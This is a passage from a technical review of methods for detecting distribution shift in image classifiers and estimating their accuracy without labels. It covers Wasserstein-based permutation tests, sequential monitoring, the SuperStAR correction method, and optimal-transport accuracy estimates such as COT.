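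Ramdas and colleagues suggest that the plain Wasserstein distance may be a poor choice for comparing samples in many dimensions because it converges slowly. This matters less for detection, since most of the error is a bias that clean batches share. But the plug-in W2 is an inefficient detector of this fault. The fault shifts every image's overall brightness by 5.54 standard deviations, so an operator who knew to check brightness would notice it within a few images. The full distance is useful when the operator doesn't know what will go wrong.

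### Permutation tests

An operator without enough clean images for a separate baseline can make one by shuffling the two sets. Tran and Schreuder do this with the sliced Wasserstein distance, but the procedure works with any distance:

1. Compute the distance T between the reference set and the batch.
2. Pool all the images, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance between the groups.
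3. Repeat step 2 B times, for example 200 times.
4. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as T, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most 0.05.

Without a shift, the labels "reference" and "batch" are arbitrary, so T is no more likely to be among the largest values than any shuffled distance. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% for any number of images, even if the two sets differ in size. Tran and Schreuder checked this with 2,000 pairs of samples, each containing 50 points from a 60-dimensional Gaussian, and measured rates of 4.8% to 5.0%.

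Shuffling is slow for the full distance because every shuffle needs a new assignment. At about a second per assignment for 1,000 images, 999 shuffles take about 17 minutes. For the sliced distance, the program projects and sorts the images once and reuses the results for every shuffle. With 3,072 pixel values per image and 200 shuffles, shuffling adds only about 6% to the computation.

The n^(-1/2) minimax rate that Tran and Schreuder proved for this test comes with conditions. For pixel values in a bounded range, they guarantee detection with a chosen probability once

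$$SW_p^p(P,Q)\ge\frac{C}{\sqrt{\min(L,n)}},$$

where L is the number of random directions, n is the size of the smaller set, and C depends on the range, p, the number of shuffles and the chosen error rates, but not on the number of pixels. The guarantee requires L to grow with n, since extra images don't help if there are too few directions. It also applies to the p-th power of the distance. Halving the smallest shift with guaranteed detection takes four times as many images for SW1 but sixteen times as many for SW2.

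A test with a good rate can still be insensitive to some faults. When Tran and Schreuder shifted only the mean of a Gaussian, their test detected the change less often than kernel tests did, though using more directions improved detection. The brightness fault is also a mean shift.

### Swapping blocks in MSW

For the multi-scale sliced distance (MSW), Haouchat and colleagues use a faster relative of the permutation test, which exchanges whole blocks of images:

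1. Divide each set into 16 blocks of equal size and pair each reference block with a block from the batch.
2. For each filter, sort the responses within every block and subtract the sorted reference values from the sorted batch values. This gives one vector of differences per pair of blocks.
3. Take the dot product of every two of these vectors and average the results.
4. Combine the averages from all filters, giving more weight to filters with steadier values.
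5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 4,096 choices of which block pairs to swap between the sets. The p-value is the share of choices that give a larger result than the original arrangement.

Without a shift, the difference vectors are independent and average zero, so their dot products also average zero. A shift pushes all the vectors in the same direction and makes the dot products positive. Swapping a pair of blocks only changes the sign of its vector, so the program doesn't have to filter or sort again. It combines the filters in six ways, puts the six results on the same scale, and uses the largest.

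Haouchat and colleagues counted 533 false alarms in 10,000 clean comparisons, against a target rate of 5%. The rates for individual image families and set sizes ranged from 4.6% to 6.0%. In their experiment with photographs sorted by object, the rate reached 17% (five false alarms in 30 runs) for one class and set size, but chance alone would produce about one such result among the about 80 combinations of class and size.

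Blocks also help when images are related. Haouchat and colleagues cut four crops from each photograph and kept all four in the same block. An operator could likewise keep neighbouring video frames together, because shuffling single frames would treat them as independent and cause false alarms.

### How dimension reduction affected detection

*Failing Loudly* by Rabanser and colleagues, the best-known early comparison of shift detectors, tested several ways of reducing the dimension of images before comparing them, though it didn't include the Wasserstein distance. They altered sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by adding noise, rotating images, making adversarial changes and removing classes, at several strengths and affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They then reduced each image to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, a sparse random projection or an autoencoder, or to the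 ten class probabilities from a ResNet-18 classifier. To compare two sets, they tested each number separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, and made the significance threshold stricter to account for the number of tests.

The table gives the share of shifts they detected at a 5% significance level.

| Reduction | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
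|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Sparse random projection | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Random projection lowered the detection rate for small batches and made almost no difference at 1,000 images. Principal components did worst at 10,000 images, perhaps because 32 components leave out the directions in which clean images vary little. The classifier's probabilities, which an operator already has, worked best at every size shown.

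These averages cover faults with very different detection rates. Using classifier probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues detected the strongest noise in 87% of cases with 1,000 images, but the weakest in only 10%, even with 10,000 images. Detection also depended on the share of images affected. With 1,000 images, they detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

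Detection can be slow in practice. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. They combined autoencoder features with a classifier's outputs, compared them by maximum mean discrepancy, and detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay.

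They also changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images per set, they detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65 to detect a change. They could detect a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but with 500 the p-value never fell below 0.1. They point out that a small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

### Testing one batch after another

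A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulates a typical stream of 100 images a day for 60 days. An operator who tested each day's batch independently at the 5% level would expect three false alarms and have a 95% chance of at least one. Kore and colleagues plotted their p-values over time without correcting for repeated testing.

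The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 60 days, the threshold becomes 0.00083, and a permutation test needs at least 1,199 shuffles to reach a p-value that low. The stricter threshold also misses weaker faults. Since the faults of interest usually last, an operator could instead require alarms on two days in a row. With independent tests at 5%, the chance of a false alarm in 60 days then falls to about 13%, but detection takes a day longer.

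Neither rule suits a stream with no planned end. One solution keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each batch by 1/(2√p), where p is that batch's p-value. Without a shift, this factor averages at most 1, so the probability that the score reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Two consecutive p-values of 0.005 raise the score from 1 to 50, while a typical unshifted batch with a p-value of 0.5 lowers it by about 30%. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitor called WATCH that uses scores of this general type, known as martingales.

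The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid regardless of earlier results. Testing every batch against the same reference set breaks this condition, because an unusual reference set can make many clean batches look shifted. Drawing new reference images for each test avoids the problem. Measuring the baseline against the same reference set reduces it, because the set's peculiarities then affect the baseline distances too.

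### Detectable and harmful shifts

Even a correct alarm doesn't mean the classifier is making more mistakes. With enough images, a good test will detect any difference, including the slant of the sixes in MNIST, which Rabanser and colleagues judged harmless. In Kore and colleagues' study, a standard measure of the classifier's accuracy hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived.

The size of the distance isn't enough to tell whether the classifier has become less accurate either. The Wasserstein distance was about equally large at the two new hospitals in Guan and Zhou's study, but the classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random tumour image above a random normal one.

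Badea and colleagues showed that a shift can be detectable without affecting a classifier's outputs. The last layer of their chest X-ray classifiers multiplies 1,024 features by a matrix W to produce 18 outputs. Adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to every image's features therefore leaves the outputs unchanged. They made six such changes and tested for a shift with 200 images per set and 999 shuffles. A test on 64 principal components of the features detected all six, while a test on five of the outputs detected none. When they altered the images themselves in 30 ways, the feature test detected a shift in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

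To find out whether a detected shift is harmful, an operator can label a few images. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell the batch from the reference set, select the images it most confidently assigns to the batch, and check the original classifier's answers on those. They report that this requires labeling 0.1% to 1% of the images. But the selected images are the most unusual, so if only part of the batch has changed, the original classifier's accuracy on them may be lower than on the whole batch.

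## Using the distance to predict and correct classifier errors

Even without labels, an operator can limit how much harm a shift of a given size could do. The loss ℓ(x) is a number that measures how far the classifier's output for image x is from the correct label. Suppose that every image has the same correct label in the batch as it would have in training. Suppose also that the loss is L-Lipschitz, so that |ℓ(x) − ℓ(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all images x and y. Then for any coupling γ of the training distribution P and the batch's distribution Q,

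$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell-\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell=\int\bigl(\ell(y)-\ell(x)\bigr)\,d\gamma(x,y)\le L\int\|x-y\|\,d\gamma(x,y).$$

For the cheapest coupling the last integral is W1(P, Q), so the expected loss rises by at most L times W1.

The optimal coupling may pair images with different labels, such as a cat with a dog, so the Lipschitz condition also has to hold for these pairs. It does if the classes are far enough apart. If images of different classes are always at least r apart and the loss lies between 0 and M, the condition holds for these pairs whenever L is at least M/r.

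The bound limits the damage, but it doesn't show that a larger distance means more damage. Take a classifier that computes a score w·x + b, where w has length 1, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. If the scores of clean cat images are normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the classifier gets 0.13% of them wrong. A fault that adds a pattern v to every image shifts the images by a Wasserstein distance of ‖v‖, but it changes each score by w·v. If v has length 5.54, like the brightness fault of 0.1, and points opposite to w, the error on cats rises to 99%. If v has the same length but points in a typical random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the error stays between about 0.1% and 0.2%.

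If the fault pushes images of cats towards the boundary, making the fault stronger always increases the error on cats. A larger distance is therefore a better sign of lower accuracy when comparing severities of one fault than when comparing different faults.

### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

A deep network applies many layers in sequence, and each can enlarge the difference between two images. If each of 50 layers stretches differences by a factor of up to 1.2, the whole network could stretch them by a factor of up to 1.2^50, or about 9,100. The true Lipschitz constant L is usually smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

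Adversarial examples show that L is still large. These are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Suppose that changing every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by two of its 255 grey levels can raise the loss from 0 to its maximum of 1. That change has length 0.43, so L is at least 2.3. With L at 2.3, the bound allows the brightness fault to raise the loss by 12.7, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. L reflects the steepest change in the loss anywhere in pixel space, and ordinary brightening is unlikely to move an image in that direction.

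The bound doesn't cover the error rate, because the 0–1 error (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) jumps at the classifier's decision boundary. Two images on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz condition. If every clean image were just inside the boundary, a tiny shift could reduce accuracy from 100% to zero.

A weaker bound does hold for the error rate. For any r > 0,

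$$\mathrm{err}(Q)\le P\bigl(x\text{ is within }r\text{ of an image the classifier gets wrong}\bigr)+\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{r}.$$

When the classifier gets a batch image wrong, that image is either within r of its clean partner in the coupling or further away. The average distance between partners is W1, so at most a fraction W1/r of the pairs are more than r apart. The error rate on the batch is therefore at most the fraction of clean images that have a misclassified image within r, plus W1/r. For the brightness fault, W1/r is below 1 only if r exceeds 5.54. If adversarial examples exist within 0.43 of nearly every clean image, the first term is close to 1 at that r, so no choice of r gives a useful bound.

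### How SuperStAR corrects a batch

Lin and colleagues use the distance without knowing L. Their method, SuperStAR, applies image corrections that bring a batch closer to a clean validation set, in the hope that accuracy also recovers. They treat this as a Markov decision process, in which a program repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward.

The state consists of the batch averages of brightness, standard deviation and entropy, computed from wavelet transforms of the grey-scale images. The eight actions are four ways of removing noise, three settings of a local contrast adjustment called CLAHE, and doing nothing. The reward is the negative of the Wasserstein distance to the validation set, plus a term meant to discourage large changes to the images. To compute the distance, Lin and colleagues convert the images to grey-scale and project them to 5,000 dimensions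 with a random orthonormal matrix.

As printed, the extra term has the problem that it penalises slight changes more than drastic ones. It uses SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. When the similarity s between the original and corrected images is below 0.994, the formula adds 20 log(1 − s) to the reward. This lowers the reward by about 99 at s = 0.993 but only 14 at s = 0.5.

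A small neural network, the policy, learns which action to choose. Lin and colleagues trained it for about 1,600 episodes on two stand-in corruptions, uniform noise and a brightness change called gamma correction, hoping it would also work on corruptions it had never seen. The reward uses neither labels nor the classifier, so the same policy can be used with several classifiers.

In use, SuperStAR works as follows:

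1. Compute the distance w₀ between the batch and the validation set.
2. Stop if a separate check judges the batch *inoperable*, meaning that the distance is unlikely to track accuracy.
3. Let the policy choose a transform, apply it to every image in the batch, and compute the new distance.
4. Stop if the new distance is at most 0.9 times w₀, or at least 0.995 times the previous distance.
5. Otherwise, keep the transform and return to step 2, up to a maximum of five transforms.

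The 0.9 rule guards against overcorrection, and the 0.995 rule ends the process when a step reduces the distance by less than 0.5%. The printed algorithm discards the transform that triggers a stop, so it would discard a first step that reduced the distance by more than 10%. This may be a misprint.

Both rules compare raw distances, which include the sampling bias. In the Gaussian example with variance 1 in all 3,072 directions, the brightness fault raises the plug-in W2 from about 76.2 to 76.4. A perfect correction would lower the distance by only 0.3%, so the 0.995 rule would reject the correction. Subtracting the no-shift baseline first would make the ratios more meaningful. The bias is probably smaller for photographs, but the threshold still depends on the dataset. Lin and colleagues changed it from 0.995 to 0.972 for CIFAR-100-C, a corruption benchmark of small images in 100 classes.

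### Results on corrupted photographs

Lin and colleagues tested SuperStAR on all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four extra ones. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 classifiers before and after correction, averaged over five severities. One classifier was trained normally and the other with AugMix, which adds distorted and blended copies of the training images. The last column gives the share of images that the check flagged as inoperable.

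| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | Judged inoperable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 28.61% → 42.81% | 41.78% → 50.93% | 0.02% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.11% → 43.44% | 41.90% → 50.87% | 0.004% |
| Contrast | 35.56% → 37.69% | 48.96% → 49.85% | 1.77% |
| Brightness | 65.17% → 65.72% | 67.35% → 68.46% | 6.99% |
| Snow | 30.51% → 29.28% | 37.89% → 36.85% | 0.18% |
| Fog | 42.79%, unchanged | 44.97%, unchanged | 30.18% |
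| Defocus blur | 35.21%, unchanged | 44.48%, unchanged | 80.35% |

With ordinary training, accuracy rose for seven corruptions, fell for three and stayed the same for nine, including every kind of blur. For snow, Lin and colleagues report a loss of 1.13 points, although the two accuracies they give differ by 1.23. Clean images kept their accuracy because SuperStAR left them unchanged.

SuperStAR's large gains are all for noise, which four of its eight actions remove. Lin and colleagues don't compare it with a simple rule that denoises every noisy batch, so it isn't clear how much the distance contributes to those gains.

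Better training can help more than correction. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, another way of distorting training images, reached 59.07% accuracy on Gaussian noise without correction, and SuperStAR added only 0.41 points. The two can also work together. For a classifier trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, correction raised accuracy on the same noise from 55.39% to 61.43%, the highest of the six classifiers tested.

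SuperStAR also handled some combinations of corruptions it had not seen in training. For impulse noise with a brightness change, it raised the accuracy of the classifier trained with both methods from 44.14% to 53.95%. It took no action for impulse noise with a contrast change. On CIFAR-100-C, the largest gain was 8.25 points, but for impulse noise it reduced one classifier's accuracy from 79.72% to 76.08%. Lin and colleagues attribute such losses to the check misclassifying these batches as operable.

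### When reducing the distance doesn't help

Lin and colleagues call a batch operable if, over a set of transforms, accuracy tends to rise as the distance falls. Checking this directly would require labels, so they train a decision tree to predict whether a batch is operable from its brightness, standard deviation and entropy. They train the tree on six stand-in corruptions at several severities, for which they know both the distance and a classifier's accuracy. That classifier can differ from the one in use, because different classifiers often rank shifted datasets the same way.

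The tree's AUC was only 0.80 on new examples of the stand-in corruptions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It classified almost every snow image as operable, but correcting snow images lowered the accuracy of all six classifiers.

Blur may often be inoperable because sampling bias can make blurred or faded batches measure closer to the reference set than clean ones. A correction that restored the contrast would then increase the distance, and SuperStAR would stop.

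An experiment on the strongest contrast corruption fits this explanation. Lin and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.995 to 1.12, which lets the distance rise by up to 12% at each step. SuperStAR then chose five transforms in a row, and each one increased the AugMix classifier's accuracy.

The stopping rules also caused SuperStAR to miss a correction for fog. The policy first chose CLAHE, which would have raised the AugMix classifier's accuracy by 4.15 points on average, but a stopping rule then ended the process and left the images unchanged. Lin and colleagues don't say which rule was responsible. They suggest that a larger validation set would give a more accurate distance and might solve the problem, but would require more computation.

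SuperStAR also has to collect a large batch of shifted images before it can start, so it helps only with shifts that last longer than the collection takes.

### A guarantee for another distance

Lin and colleagues' guarantee for SuperStAR uses total variation, not the Wasserstein distance. A classifier's error rises by at most a constant times the total variation between the clean and corrected distributions, and the constant can be 1. The result is correct, but one step in the printed proof is wrong because it replaces the error with a constant, which leaves an integral that is always zero.

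However, SuperStAR reduces the Wasserstein distance, which can be tiny even when total variation is at its maximum of 1, as in the earlier example of invisible noise. A small total variation does limit the Wasserstein distance, since W1 is at most 55.4 times the total variation for 32 by 32 colour images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Denoising is unlikely to reproduce the distribution of clean photographs exactly, so total variation may stay close to 1 even after a successful correction. The theorem then puts no useful limit on the error rate. If total variation falls, the upper limit on the error falls too, but the error itself may not.

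### Fitting a line from distance to accuracy

An operator can also skip the correction and use the distance to predict accuracy. This requires some assumption about the shift. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* that without such an assumption, the unlabelled images could have any labels, so no method could predict accuracy.

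One approach assumes that distance and accuracy are related in the same way under new shifts as under simulated ones. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made thousands of altered copies of labelled datasets by replacing backgrounds and changing properties such as colour, sharpness and rotation. For each copy, they measured the classifier's accuracy and the Fréchet distance to the training set. This distance uses the same formula as FID, but with features from the classifier. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91, so copies further from the training set usually had lower accuracy.

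They then fitted a straight line and used it to predict accuracy on real datasets:

| Test dataset | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.46% | 26.28% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.08% | 50.14% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.13% | 83.87% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.40% | 79.77% |

Two predictions are within three points and two are off by about 14. So even when distance and accuracy are closely linked on simulated shifts, a real dataset may not fit the same line.

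The pathology study by Guan and Zhou shows an even clearer failure. Besides the Wasserstein distance, they measured the Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by the spread of the reference data. The Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times the baseline at the new hospital where the classifier got worse and about 270 times the baseline at the new hospital where it improved slightly.

Guan and Zhou got the right warning from the classifier's outputs. They averaged how far the predicted tumour probability was from 0.5 and doubled the result, so that 0 means complete uncertainty and 1 complete confidence. This index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the first hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the second. They tested 20 batches from each hospital, but two hospitals are still weak evidence for a general rule.

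### Optimal transport on predicted labels

The simplest estimate based on outputs is *average confidence*, which averages the highest class probability for each image and uses the result as the estimated accuracy. Classifiers are often overconfident on shifted images, so this tends to underestimate the error.

Lu and colleagues correct for this with *Confidence Optimal Transport* (COT), which uses the Wasserstein distance between predictions and labels instead of between images. COT assumes that each class is as common in the batch as in training. It assigns labels to the images in those proportions, choosing the assignment to which the classifier gave the highest average probability. The estimated error is 1 minus that average.

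Suppose the training images were half cats and half dogs, and a batch contains four images with cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The classifier labels all four as cats, and average confidence gives an estimated error of 20%. COT has to label two of them as dogs to match the training proportions, and choosing the last two gives the smallest total distance between the probabilities and the labels. The distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, so the estimated error is their average, 40%. If the batch really contains two dogs, the true error is 50%.

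Lu and colleagues prove that the COT error estimate is never lower than the average-confidence estimate. A variant called COTT counts the images whose transport cost exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the estimate is correct on labelled clean images.

COT mostly avoids the dimension problem because the convergence rate depends on the simpler of the two distributions, and the labels occupy only one point per class. The calculation takes about ten seconds for 10,000 images.

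### Agreement between models

If two independently trained classifiers give different answers for an image, at least one of them is wrong. The simplest agreement method estimates the error as the share of images on which they disagree. It fails when both classifiers make the same mistakes.

A refinement called *agreement-on-the-line* uses many classifiers. Their accuracies on clean and shifted images often lie close to a straight line, and so do the rates at which pairs of them agree. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so an operator can use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted images. Lin and colleagues considered this method for SuperStAR's reward, but chose the Wasserstein distance because it doesn't depend on the classifiers and avoids the computation needed to run many of them.

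### Head-to-head comparisons

*MANO* (2024) compared several of these methods on 12 groups of datasets, using R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. COT had a higher average R² than the Fréchet distance in every group. On ImageNet-C, R² was 0.993 for COT and 0.855 for the Fréchet distance, and on PACS, which includes sketches and paintings, it was 0.857 and 0.548. The Fréchet distance still had a rank correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on ImageNet-C, so it put those corruptions in nearly the right order even though a straight line didn't fit them well.

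Lu and colleagues compared the average error of the estimates. On ImageNet-C, it was 6.5 percentage points for simple agreement, 3.2 for COT and 1.4 for COTT. On images from a new hospital, simple agreement had the lowest error, at 5.2 points, compared with 5.7 for COTT and 7.3 for COT.

Newer methods don't improve on COT everywhere. *ALSA* (2025) uses the classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing labels with a blend of the classifier's predictions and those of the image–text network CLIP. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, that three papers report for CIFAR-10-C. ATC estimates accuracy as the share of images whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on clean data.

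| Paper | Average confidence | ATC | COT | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 9.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 (COTT) |
| *ALSA* | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 (better of two versions) |
| Li and colleagues | 14.2 | 14.1 | 9.0 | 3.2 |

COT's error varies fourfold between papers, partly because they tested different classifiers. Li and colleagues included classifiers saved at different stages of training. Across their 18 test collections, their method was off by an average of 6.5 points, COTT by 6.7, COT by 7.7 and simple agreement by 14.9. On ImageNet-C, however, COTT was off by 2.1 points and their method by 4.8.

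None of these comparisons tests the Wasserstein distance between the images themselves. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) say that the link between the size of a shift and accuracy is often inconsistent. They compared 12 measures based on classifier outputs. The nuclear norm, which is large when predictions are confident and spread over many classes, had the highest average R² at 0.984, followed by COT at 0.971. Average confidence had an average R² of 0.863.

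An operator who needs a cautious figure may prefer a lower bound on accuracy to a best estimate. *ODD* (2025) computes such a bound from unlabelled images. Its bound is closer to the true accuracy than an earlier one, Dis², but exceeds the true accuracy somewhat more often.

COT becomes unreliable when the mix of classes changes. Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer in ImageNet-C and found that COT and the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence continued to track accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests confidence-based methods on a more extreme change, using test sets that contain only the two rarest classes. COT's assumption about class shares would fail completely on such a batch.
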